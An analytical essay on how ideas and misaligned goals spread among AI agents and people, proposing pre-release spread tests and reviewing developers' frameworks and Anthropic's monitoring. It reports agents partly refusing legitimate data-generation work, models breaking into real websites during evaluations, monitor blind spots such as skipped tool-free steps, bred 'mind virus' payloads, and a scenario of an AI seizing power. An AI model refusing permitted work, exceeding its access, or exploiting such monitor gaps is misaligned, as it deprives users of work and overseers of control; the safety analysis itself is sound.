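Subliminal learning requires training, so it could spread a trait during use only if a developer kept training the model. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversation could have a similar effect. They ran chains of six agents on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model in which some numbers happen to be linked to animals. For example, telling it to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

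The researchers tried every number from 000 to 999 and picked the ten that worked best for each animal. They told only the first agent to love one of these numbers and to spread that love. The first agent talked to the second, the second to the third, and so on. The researchers then asked each agent for its favourite animal 200 times and discarded the few conversations in which an agent had mentioned the target animal.

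Talking about any number changed the answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random numbers. The table shows the rate at which agents named the lion after talking about a linked number, divided by the rate after talking about a random one.

| Position in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest number | 65.6 | 24.7 | 23.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
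| Average of ten numbers | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The bias therefore weakened but didn't disappear. The difference from random numbers was still statistically clear for six of the ten animals at the fourth agent and for three at the last.

These multiples make the effect sound larger than it was. The number with the strongest effect made the first agent name the lion 1,386 times as often as the model does without such a conversation. No agent can name it more than 100% of the time, so the normal rate must be below about 0.07%. The last agent named it 9.4 times as often as normal, which is less than 0.7% of its answers.

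The researchers also used multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions to look for numbers that made agents more or less truthful. In a chain of three agents, the average gap in accuracy between "truthful" and "deceitful" numbers was 1.0 percentage points for the first agent and 0.4 for the last. The last agent was right about 74% of the time with either kind of number, compared with 78.7% for a model that hadn't been through a conversation. Talking about numbers apparently lowered accuracy much more than the choice of number did. The original subtitle of *Thought Virus* called this "viral misalignment", but the conference version uses "subliminal biases", which fits the results better.

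Redwood Research mentions hidden transmission as a speculative concern, but expects that any serious misbehaviour it caused in current models would be noticeable. In these chains, the agents openly discussed how much they liked a number, so only its link to lions was hidden. They didn't need to pass that link on, because every copy of the model already had it. Weckbecker and colleagues expect that agents running on a different model could take up the love of 613 and pass it on without becoming any fonder of lions.

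## What a test before release could measure, and what developers test now

A developer could run most of these experiments on a model before releasing it, and two proposals suggest how.

The more direct test is to plant ideas among agents doing realistic work and see which of them spread. The settings would include simulated governments, multiplayer games and copies of Reddit or Facebook. An outside organisation could run the tests. Truthful and helpful ideas could spread without counting against the model, unless they became dogma.

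Redwood Research suggests testing long-term memory. The developer would ask the model to help write synthetic memory banks containing misaligned ideas, then measure how readily those ideas spread. The model can help because it starts out mostly well behaved in the scenario that worries Redwood. Neither proposal specifies how many trials to run or how much spread is too much.

### Choosing the ideas and the agents

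A test needs true and harmless ideas as well as harmful ones, because a model that never passed anything on would get a perfect score on the harmful ideas but be useless in a team. If 20% of agents adopt a false claim about a piece of software and 80% adopt a true claim presented in the same way, the agents are telling the two apart fairly well. If only 20% adopt the true claim too, they are ignoring the evidence.

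The ideas should match in length, style and how strongly they ask the reader to share them. Some should contain no such request, because a model may reject text that openly asks to be copied but still repeat an interesting claim. The tester should also hide some ideas from the people who train the model. Otherwise the model may learn to resist only the ideas in the test.

Agents can also come up with an idea independently, as probably happened with spirals and lobsters. The tester therefore needs identical groups with no planted idea. If a share *a* of agents hold the idea in the seeded groups and a share *b* hold it in the others, the chance that an agent caught it from the seeding is roughly

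$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

With 30% in the seeded groups and 10% in the others, this is 22%.

The tester also has to fix the hosts and the network, which means setting the agents' instructions, memory system, tools and tasks, and deciding which agents interact and for how long. Any of these can change the result as much as a different model would. The tester then changes only the model, with the previous release as the obvious baseline. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a *p* of 50% and a *p* of 60% requires about 385 trials per model. The test should also include other companies' models, because the new model will interact with them once it is in use.

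The tester should define infection before the first trial. A workable definition has two parts, which the tester records separately after clearing an agent's context: whether the agent still acts on the idea, and whether it raises the idea with a new agent. Only an agent that does both is a full host, but agents that do only one help explain why an idea stopped spreading.

The infected agents then meet new ones, for at least five hops. At each hop the tester estimates *p* and checks fidelity. For example, a judge who doesn't know the hop number could count how many of the idea's ten main points survive. Testing persistence requires separate trials, in which agents restart several times and do unrelated work before the tester checks them again. Many short chains are better than one big one, because everything late in a single chain may descend from one odd retelling.

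People are harder to include in a test. A developer could pay volunteers to pass messages along a chain, but for social media posts it could only predict how far they spread on average, because nobody can predict well which individual posts will become hits.

### Originating, adopting and relaying

A single infection rate combines a model's tendencies to come up with harmful ideas, accept them from others, and pass them on. A model can have one of these tendencies without the others. In the RogueHandoff tests, for example, models that almost never took a harmful action during a legitimate task often completed a harmful action that was already under way.

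| Tendency | Set-up | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Originating | Agents work with no planted idea | Harmful ideas that appear anyway |
| Adopting | A scripted agent presents the same idea to every agent | Agents that still hold it after a restart |
| Relaying | The tester puts the idea in an agent's memory and introduces a standard newcomer | Attempts to pass it on, and newcomers that adopt it |

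The scripted agent and the standard newcomer matter because they stay the same when the model changes. If the new model were both sender and receiver, the tester couldn't tell whether a high *p* came from persuasive senders or gullible receivers.

The distinction also affects what a developer should fix. When *R* is 0.9, ten original cases lead to an average of 100 cases in total. The developer can bring that down to 50 by halving the number of original cases or by lowering *R* to 0.8. When *R* is above 1, reducing the number of original cases mostly delays the outbreak, so reducing adoption and relaying matters much more.

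In a mixed population, the model that passes on an idea and the model that adopts it can come from different companies. A model that readily relays ideas but seldom adopts them would look safe when tested only with copies of itself. It could still be very effective at spreading an idea to another company's agents if an attacker planted that idea in its memory.

Originating is the hardest of the three to measure because the tester can't plant the event and has to wait for it, and a rare event may never occur during the test. For adopting and relaying, the tester can start from the rare event and examine what would happen next.

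### What a clean result proves

Suppose 300 newcomers meet an infected agent and none of them catches the idea. The true *p* could still be above zero. The largest value that would give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05,$$

which gives a *p* of about 1%. In general, *n* clean trials show with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

A *p* below 1% can still be unsafe, because *R* is *p* times the number of contacts. With 1,000 contacts per host, *R* could be as high as 10. Agents could plausibly have that many contacts, since a note in a shared codebase reaches every instance that opens the file, with no further effort from its author. The table shows how many clean trials a tester needs to rule out growth.

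| Contacts per host | *p* must be below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | About 30 |
| 100 | 1% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

These are the best cases, in which no newcomer catches the idea. If one in 30,000 does, the upper limit on *R* at 10,000 contacts rises from 1 to about 1.6, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second infection, to bring it back to 1. A judge that wrongly reports an infection once in 1,000 trials would also produce about 30 false reports in 30,000 trials, and a person would have to read every one.

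The trials also have to be independent, which they usually aren't. If the 300 trials consist of 15 ideas with 20 trials each, the results for one idea will resemble each other. With *m* trials per idea and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the 300 trials are worth only about

$$\frac{300}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.1 that is 103, and the limit on *p* rises from 1% to about 2.9%. Adding new ideas therefore helps more than repeating old ones. And if a few agents have far more contacts than the rest, an idea can grow at a lower average *p* than the table suggests.

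Testing relaying and adoption separately, then multiplying the two rates, takes fewer trials. If 400 agents with the idea in memory never try to pass it on, and 400 newcomers who hear a direct pitch for it never adopt it, each rate is below about 0.92%. This uses a slightly stricter confidence level so that both limits hold together at least 95% of the time. The product is below 0.0085%, so 800 trials instead of 30,000 would be enough to put *R* below 0.85, even with 10,000 contacts.

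The multiplication assumes that the pitch in the adoption test is as persuasive as the ones agents would really make. The rare agent that decides to spread an idea might also argue for it best. If no agent in the test relays the idea, the tester has no real pitches to use and must write some.

A developer can also make a smaller test sufficient by reducing the number of contacts between instances. Redwood Research suggests giving a model several independent memory banks. If 10,000 instances share a single bank, a harmful note can reach nearly all of them. If the developer splits them into 100 groups of 100 with no other contact, each instance can reach at most 99 others, and 300 trials without transmission are enough to rule out growth. The drawback is that useful knowledge can't spread between groups either.

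The contacts in a test may also differ from those in real use. Twenty turns of private conversation probably persuade more agents than one line in a long file, so a limit based on the conversations may be too pessimistic for the file, but it could be too optimistic for an agent that reads the same line every morning for a month.

### Selection over a long deployment

Even 30,000 clean trials apply only to the ideas the tester chose. In real use, agents would write millions of notes, keep some, rewrite them and lose the rest, so the notes left after a year would be the ones with traits that made agents likely to keep them.

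If the catchiness of notes follows a bell curve, the catchiest of 1,000 notes will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the catchiest of a million about 4.9. After this first round, the surviving notes become the starting point for the next set, which is sorted in the same way.

Redwood Research points out that even a synthetic memory bank as large as the real one would lack this history. The history comes from deployment, which is far larger than anything a testing budget could cover.

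Breeding ideas in the laboratory, as in the mind virus experiments, is a partial substitute. It fits many rounds of selection into a few days and can produce ideas much catchier than a person would write. But it selects for whatever the tester scores, while real memories survive for other reasons, such as being useful for the work. A harmful idea attached to a useful tip might persist in a real memory bank even if laboratory breeding would never select it.

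Some of the testing therefore has to happen after release. Redwood suggests repeating alignment audits during deployment, though it acknowledges that they are expensive and that the audit team may already be busy with the next model. A cheaper option is to track memory bank statistics, such as how often notes refer to a particular thing, and to look for memories that change how agents behave. A developer could also copy the real memory bank into a sealed environment every few weeks, give it to fresh instances and run the same protocol on notes that have survived actual use. This would measure what selection has produced so far but wouldn't predict its later results.

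Redwood expected research on countermeasures to be more productive once models made better use of long-term memory. It wasn't clear whether the ideas would spread through text, stored lists of numbers or further training, and a test built for one could miss the others. Nor was it clear how to build a realistic test case, because a tester who scripts some of the agents has to decide which ones misbehave and what they can do. These are good reasons not to settle on one fixed benchmark now, but they are less persuasive as reasons to wait, since agents already share codebases and text files.

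### Rules on persuasion and manipulation

Developers' published rules mostly deal with a neighbouring risk, which is that a model will persuade or manipulate the people who use it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The original 2023 version tracked persuasion as a risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and has since dealt with it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

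OpenAI returned to the subject a year later, in May 2026, when it announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The framework explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. This category covers the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference.

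The other three risks are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, OpenAI gives three tiers of capability with examples and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Manipulation has no such tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than evaluating models beforehand.

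It is reasonable not to test the spread of influence operations before release, because their success depends on accounts, budgets and audiences that don't exist in a laboratory, and forecasts of what people will share have a poor record. These are weak reasons for not testing spread among agents, since a developer can build the agents, their memories and their network before release. The tiers for loss of control don't cover this kind of spread. They describe what one model can do, such as completing long projects or evading monitors, but not whether other models would adopt its behaviour.

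The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that companies signing the code must assess. It defines the risk as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. A chatbot can reach a large population by talking to each person separately, so a company could assess this risk without checking whether people repeat what the chatbot tells them.

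Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it. This threshold also concerns the person in the conversation, so a model whose claims people readily repeated could stay well below it if it persuaded nobody very strongly.

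Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. A test of how readily ideas spread would fit into the internal-use stage, when many instances first work alongside each other, but none of the stages specifically covers this.

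### What the risk reports cover

Companies also publish reports on individual models. Redwood Research checked five of them for any discussion of misalignment that spreads during deployment.

| Report | Analysis of loss of control | Spread during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 | Nothing substantive | Not discussed |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Nothing substantive | Not discussed |
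| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Nothing substantive, but more relevant evidence, such as on monitoring | Not discussed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | An overall assessment | Not discussed |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | An overall assessment | Discussed in section 5.5.3 |

The xAI entry stands out because Grok is Redwood's main real-world example of such spread. Redwood's survey also leaves out that Anthropic made nearly the same argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before the Mythos report.

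The argument in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) starts with an instance of Mythos that becomes misaligned after encountering something unusual. To spread its new goal, it would have to edit code, send internal messages or ask users to post things, all of which produce text that automated monitors or employees read. If a large piece of such text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably notice it. The first attempts would also probably fail or cause obvious misbehaviour, which would give a warning. Anthropic considers secret codes unlikely, because recent models struggle to invent complex ones that monitors can't read.

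In the February version, Anthropic also argued that a single instance of Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe within one context window, so it would need help from others. Anthropic dropped that sentence from the Mythos version and added a passage on spread through the open internet, where there is less monitoring. It rated this risk as low because few people outside the company could use Mythos, a reason that wouldn't apply to a model on general sale.

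How good the rest of the argument is depends on how much the monitors see. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the company's August 2026 report, which describes the monitoring in detail. One monitor reads a 25% sample of the prompts and answers in which common coding agents might take an impactful action. For some other internal traffic the sample is only 0.2%. If a harmful idea appears in *n* transcripts and the monitor reads a random share *f* of them, the chance that it reads at least one is

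$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If something appears in 25% of transcripts, a sample of ten has a 94% chance of including it at least once. If it appears in 0.2%, a sample of 300 has only a 45% chance. Anthropic's "hundreds of instances" are therefore plenty in the well-covered areas but not enough elsewhere.

According to thezvi, the monitor looks for things like sabotage, deception of users and attempts to avoid oversight. It might therefore miss a note that urges other agents to care more about AI welfare. It also skips steps in which the agent uses no tools, so an agent that only talks would be harder to catch. A second stage of filtering removes most of the false alarms, but for some kinds of test case it also removes most of the real ones. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week.

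Recent events don't inspire much confidence that somebody would notice quickly. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and broke into real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. In another case, agents partly refused to invent new kinds of data that would make models misaligned, and staff discovered this three days later while reading a notebook by hand. OpenAI wiped one of its agents' message boards without knowing that it existed. In each case, nobody noticed the odd behaviour while it was happening. However, Anthropic's argument is about an outbreak of a harmful goal inside a normally monitored deployment, which none of these was, and three days is within the time that the argument allows.

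Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's analysis of Mythos is largely right but poorly connected to the rest of the report, since the later sections on overall risk never refer to it. It recommends that Anthropic add spread between instances to its list of pathways to serious harm, and assess whether the model's motivations stay stable during deployment instead of assuming that they do. The August report lists eight pathways, and spread between instances isn't one of them. The closest is a rogue copy of the model that keeps running inside the company, which doesn't cover ideas that can spread through authorised copies.

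None of these rules and reports includes a measurement of onward transmission in its coverage of manipulation and spread. The rules on manipulation cover a model's influence on the people it talks to. Anthropic's two sections on propagation consider how misalignment might pass from one instance to another, but they contain no experiment in which this happens, no value for *p* and no estimate of contacts per host. They rely on the claim that people or monitors would notice in time.

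Anthropic could test that claim with little effort by planting a harmless, distinctive idea among its internal agents, without telling the staff who monitor them, and recording how far it spreads before anyone reports it. A delay in reporting matters a great deal if the idea spreads easily. If each host produces three new ones every 12 hours, an outbreak that goes unnoticed for three days has 729 new hosts in its sixth generation alone.

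## Whether spread should count as a risk

Something spread in every case so far, but researchers measured different things, and the model's contribution ranged from almost all of the spread to none of it.

| What spread | Route | What researchers measured | Did it last? | How much depended on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot words | Model to user, then perhaps between people | Frequency in papers and podcasts | "Delve" faded, some others stayed | A lot for the choice of words, unknown for later spread |
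| Better Go play | Programs to professionals | Quality and novelty of moves | Yes, but players kept using the programs | A lot |
| Puzzle solutions | Machine to person, then person to person | Scores and strategies in each generation | One or two people in one experiment, four generations in 9 of 15 populations in another | A lot for the discovery, less for its survival |
| Songs in Music Lab | Listeners who saw download counts | Download shares in parallel worlds | Not tested | Nothing, since people wrote the songs |
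| AI-made misinformation on X | Posters, the ranking algorithm and reposts | Reposts, likes and views | Unknown | Unknown |
| Spiral personas | Chatbot to user, then users' posts to other chatbots | Number and activity of accounts | Half of the accounts were still active after four months | Apparently a lot, since activity fell when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o |
| Lobster religion on Moltbook | Agents' posts, perhaps with help from owners | Counts of members and posts | For a while after its main promoter slowed down | Unclear |
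| Infectious images | Software that copied them between agents | Share of agents infected | As long as the image stayed in an album | Little |
| Mind viruses | Messages and files | New hosts per meeting | 20 hops for some payloads | A lot, along with the agents' instructions |
| Grok's "MechaHitler" name | Posts, a human meme, then web search | Nothing systematic | About a week | Partly, along with xAI's prompts |
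| Attack on Hugging Face | A shared message board | Share of agents that joined | Until the agents stopped running | Unknown |

In most of these cases, the machine influenced its first audience easily, and later steps either worked less well or went unmeasured. The main exceptions are infectious images and payloads with copying instructions, which kept most of their content as they passed through many agents. Where the influence lasted, the audience usually still had access to the source, as the Go players did, or the content sat in a file that an agent read again later. The biggest difference between the cases is who did the copying. How the model assesses an image hardly matters when software copies it, but the model's training matters a great deal when an agent has to accept an idea and then decide to mention it. Developers have the least control and the poorest data when people do the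 copying.

The argument for treating spread as a safety property goes roughly as follows:

1. Copying multiplies the effect of a single output.
2. Ideas survive because they spread well, not because they are true or good for anyone.
3. The model accounts for part of the spread, and its developer can change that part.
4. Developers can measure that part well enough to act on the result.

So developers should evaluate it. The last two premises are much stronger for AI agents than for people.

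### Copying, harm and good ideas

If a model produces *s* original cases of an idea and each host does harm *h*, the expected total when *R* is below 1 is

$$\text{harm} = \frac{s\,h}{1-R}.$$

Copying therefore matters a lot only when *R* is fairly close to 1. At *R* = 0.2 it adds 25% to the harm, and at *R* = 0.9 it multiplies the harm by ten. Nobody has measured *R* among people for an idea that came from a chatbot. The average Twitter cascade has 1.3 posts, which corresponds to an *R* of about 0.23. If chatbot ideas spread similarly, a chatbot with millions of users will do most of its harm directly.

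Still, the formula can change which outputs look worst. An idea that does one unit of harm per host and has an *R* of 0.95 causes 20 units of harm per original case, twice as much as an idea that does ten units and never spreads. A test of single answers would rank the second idea as more harmful.

Harm isn't always proportional to the number of agents involved. Ten agents that delete the same file do no more damage than one, while hundreds of agents working together may break into a system that none of them could break into alone.

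One objection is that good ideas spread too. In the formula, a useful idea has a negative *h*, so copying multiplies its benefit, and a developer who lowers *R* for everything loses that benefit. For example, people learned the puzzle strategy from machines. Agents given a warning also sometimes persuaded agents infected with mind viruses to delete their payloads, which a model that never passed anything on couldn't do.

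The objection is right that spread is a risk only when combined with harm. The LessWrong proposal for testing spread, *frontier labs need an antimemetics division*, accepts this and counts only falsehoods and antisocial ideas against a model. It also calls the ideas that language models have spread so far "remarkably tame", apart from the OpenAI incident.

Deciding which ideas are harmful is harder than the proposal suggests. Papadopoulos and colleagues classed concern for AI welfare as mostly benign, but in Redwood Research's main scenario the same concern grows over many rounds of notes until the AI tries to take power. A tester would probably do better to judge an idea by what its hosts do after adopting it than by its topic.

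### Ideas that no longer need people

Few people would dispute that false or useless ideas can spread. Some researchers make the stronger claim that AI could remove a limit on how harmful a successful idea can be. They study gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) explains what has limited the spread of harmful ideas. Until now, every idea has needed people to remember it and pass it on. Ideas often spread because they helped their communities do well, and they tended to disappear if they ruined the communities that held them. This ruled out the very worst ideas, though plenty of harmful ones have lasted for centuries.

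In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Jan Kulveit gives the example of Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa. In 1856 she had a vision promising that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. People killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today, because it destroyed the community that believed in it.

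Kulveit compares an idea that harms the people who hold it to a disease that kills its hosts too quickly to spread well. This limit on harm disappears if the disease spreads mainly in another species, because human deaths then have little effect on its spread. In the same way, an idea that spreads mainly between AIs could survive however much it harmed people.

A small extension of the branching model shows when this would happen. Suppose each host passes an idea to *R*ₚ people and *R*ₐ AI agents on average, and the idea's harmful effects remove a share *d* of its human hosts before they can pass it on. Then

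$$R = (1-d)\,R_p + R_a.$$

With *R*ₚ = 1.5 and no AI hosts, the idea stops growing once it removes more than a third of its human hosts. If *R*ₐ is 0.7, it can remove up to 80% of them and still grow. If *R*ₐ is above 1, it can remove all of them and still grow. The limit weakens gradually as AIs do more of the copying, and disappears only when an idea can sustain itself among AIs alone. The payloads that researchers bred could sustain themselves this way in the laboratory if each host had a few contacts, but nobody has found an idea that clearly does so in public.

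Kulveit and colleagues expect ideas to spread more through AI copying if AIs can easily understand and transmit them, or if they benefit AI systems. Their early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and the text became available for training later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in unrelated models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

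Kulveit's essay also describes how, in May 2024, Google's AI repeated an 11-year-old Reddit joke as real advice, recommending glue to keep cheese on pizza. A journalist tried it and wrote an article, which AIs then cited when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. People did essential parts of the copying in both cases, so the cases show humans and AIs spreading an idea together, but not that ideas can spread without human hosts.

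Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that AI systems that train on each other's outputs could pass on useful strategies in forms that people can't understand, which would split human and machine culture. These strategies might be harmless, but people would have trouble checking.

### Human choice still selects

When an idea can survive without people, one limit on how much it harms them is gone, but nothing new pushes it towards harming them. One commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people to survive, yet there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Another replied that we should expect such ideas to be neutral for the Xhosa rather than harmful. The same reasoning suggests that most ideas spreading among AIs would have no particular effect on people.

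Kulveit does predict a pressure that favors ideas that convince people to spend their resources on spreading them, such as the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors. But an idea that depends on its supporters' money would lose that money if it ruined them, so a version of the old limit would remain.

AI hosts also depend on people, who pay for the computers and can switch them off. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention strings of text that a model repeats as soon as it reads them. These spread effectively but leave the agent unable to do anything else. A company would presumably notice that its agents had stopped working, so the worst of these strings might not last long in real use.

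People select among models as well as ideas. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that they do this by training models on human feedback and by choosing some products over others. Kulveit and colleagues also accept that people steer culture deliberately, through education, criticism and moderation, and note that companies now usually modify their chatbots to prevent Sydney-like behaviour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power.

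Part of the disagreement is about what a language model is. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans see large models as a cultural technology, closer to markets or the printing press than to an intelligent agent. On that view, a model rearranges what people have made, and it is still people who adopt ideas. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies could not replace people in copying culture, whereas AI could eventually do so at every stage. The experiments with agents support their claim about what is possible, but don't establish how common it is.

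Activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents, suggests that people were still doing much of the selecting in early 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the fact that agents running on OpenClaw wake up on a schedule, so a post that a person tells anagent to make will usually break the rhythm. Li divided the standard deviation of the time between an agent's posts by the average time. A value below 0.5 suggested that the agent was posting on its own schedule, and a value above 1 suggested that a person was involved.

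Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the platform's design, and one was mixed.

The timing test is clever but indirect, since an agent can post irregularly because its software crashed, and one that posts regularly may be following its owner's script. Li's other signs of human influence, such as promotional language, had no clear relation to the timing. Li's main check came from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Agents with irregular timing returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This is consistent with attentive owners running them, but it doesn't show who wrote any particular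 post.

Li also found that threads faded quickly as agents replied to each other. The half-life was 0.58 levels of replies for threads that people had started and 0.72 for autonomous ones, so about 30% and 38% of a thread's character survived each level. Perhaps agents are slightly better at keeping up topics that other agents choose.

This does not mean that human choice selects for truth. People fought to keep GPT-4o partly because they liked its warmth, and when El and Zou trained models to please simulated audiences, most rates of misleading content rose. Sahoo (2026) adds in *Memetic Capture* that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge cultural change. If AI slowly changed what people wanted, they might not notice any loss. This is possible, but it makes the strong claim very hard to test, because users could be content after either a harmless change or a disastrous one.

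A safety test requires only the weaker claim that ideas can spread well without being true or useful, so developers can't assume that bad ones will die out by themselves. But the harmful ideas that researchers bred spread less well than the benign ones on most models, so training currently hinders harmful ideas.

### The developer's share

The next objection is that platforms and users decide how far an idea travels, whatever the model writes. There is a lot of evidence for this. On Twitter, the poster's past success predicted reposts far better than the content did. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-made misinformation got 16% more reposts, but partisan followings could explain some of the difference. The people who posted it leaned further to the political right than those who posted other flagged content, but the researchers could estimate this for only about a third of the posts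 and didn't include it in the regressions. On Moltbook, posts that followed the platform's own suggestions received 4.9 times as much engagement as others.

Halving the chance that a contact succeeds lowers *R* as much as halving the number of contacts. A developer who could lower that chance could therefore prevent some outbreaks, even if platforms cause most of the variation in reach. It remains an open question whether developers can lower it.

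Developers can clearly affect how readily ideas spread among agents, because the same payload infected about half of the new agents on one model and none on another. A one-paragraph warning also stopped payloads that had spread reliably, but the company that deploys an agent can add or remove such a warning as easily as the developer can.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a habit that ChatGPT picked up in training. After GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word. "Goblin" therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as in other responses.

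The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers to the same problem higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, probably because behaviour learned in one setting can carry over to others. Some of the model's goblin-filled answers also became training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data.

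This is good evidence that a developer can change what its model originates. It doesn't show whether people repeated the word "goblin", and OpenAI couldn't stop anyone who had picked it up from using it. Once someone has copied an output, the developer has much less influence over how it spreads from person to person. It could make future outputs less catchy, but whether people share a post depends mostly on the poster, the audience and the platform.

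### Is testing for persuasion enough?

A developer that has already tested how well its model persuades people might not need a separate test of how readily the model's ideas spread. A persuasion score would predict an idea's spread if every convinced reader passed the idea on at the same rate.

How convincing an idea is often doesn't match how far it spreads. AI-made posts on X were less believable but reposted more, and some mind virus payloads convinced one agent but spread no further.

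Persuasion tests are also less common than the objection assumes. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion before release, Fortune (2025) reported. A company that doesn't run persuasion tests can hardly cite them as a reason to skip a test of spread.

Whether developers can measure spread well enough depends on what they are deciding. A developer choosing between two versions of an agent needs to know only which one relays harmful instructions more often, and existing methods can show that. Measurement is less adequate for judging whether an outbreak could happen in use, because the developer would also need to know how many contacts each agent will have. It is weakest for human audiences, where a developer can compare averages over many posts but can't predict most individual hits.

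### Free expression and propaganda

Restrictions on catchy ideas could threaten free expression. Songs, slogans and protest movements all spread by repetition, and a regulator with power over "antisocial" ideas could easily use that power against unpopular opinions. A company might do the same by training its model to write dull arguments for causes it dislikes.

How much a limit on spread restricts people's speech depends on who does the copying. Forbidding a company's coding agents to copy strangers' instructions into their own system prompts doesn't restrict anyone's speech, but forbidding a chatbot to help someone write a memorable campaign slogan does, even if the person can still write it alone. Tests of how ideas spread among agents are therefore much easier to defend than limits on how appealing a model's writing may be.

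Sahoo would go much further. Companies would need authorisation before releasing new types of AI cultural application, and would have to show that these were culturally safe. Panels of citizens, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for minority communities, would set binding standards. Sahoo wants this diversity partly because rules written by one dominant culture could marginalise all the others. Diverse panels might help, but prior approval would still give officials and panels a great deal of power over what people can read and make. Having to prove cultural safety would also give companies a strong reason to avoid anything controversial.

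The other worry is that propagandists could optimize for a spreadability score. Papadopoulos and colleagues have already used such scores to breed their payloads. Claude models refused to write mind viruses, so the researchers used the open model Kimi K2.5, which usually complied. An attacker could do the same today without waiting for a developer to publish anything.

A service that scores any text on request would help an attacker most. A developer can instead publish average spread rates for broad types of idea and keep its most effective payloads private. Outside testers would still need access to check the results. Advertisers and campaigns can already test messages on real people, so a developer's averages for human audiences would probably add little.

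### Three policies

A developer could refuse to release a model whose score is too high, publish the score without setting a limit, or watch for spread once the model is in use. These policies rely on different parts of the argument.

| | Release threshold | Published measurement | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying multiplies harm | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Selection ignores truth and benefit | Needed, unless the threshold covers only ideas already known to be harmful | Not needed, but makes the figures more worrying | Not needed, but makes monitoring more useful |
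| The developer can change the model's share | Needed | Not needed if customers can act on the figures | Somebody must be able to intervene |
| Measurement is good enough | Must link a score to a level of danger | Must allow fair comparisons between models | Must detect spread in use |

Using spread as a release threshold is the hardest to justify. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk tracked in this way to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. Spread among agents is plausible and fairly new, and researchers can measure it in a fixed set-up. Its severity is less clear, since infected agents in the laboratory rarely took seriously harmful actions. Developers can usually reset an infected agent, although any agent they miss could reinfect the others. Among people, the spread of catchy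 falsehoods is an old problem, and nobody can measure well how much a model contributes to it.

A limit on *R* is also hard to set, because *R* depends on how customers connect their agents as well as on the model. If the limit were 1, which seems a natural choice, a model might stay below it with 10 contacts per host but exceed it with 50. Any limit would therefore have to specify a type of deployment as well as the model. It would be easier to justify for a narrow danger, such as agents that pass on openly destructive instructions, than for ideas in general.

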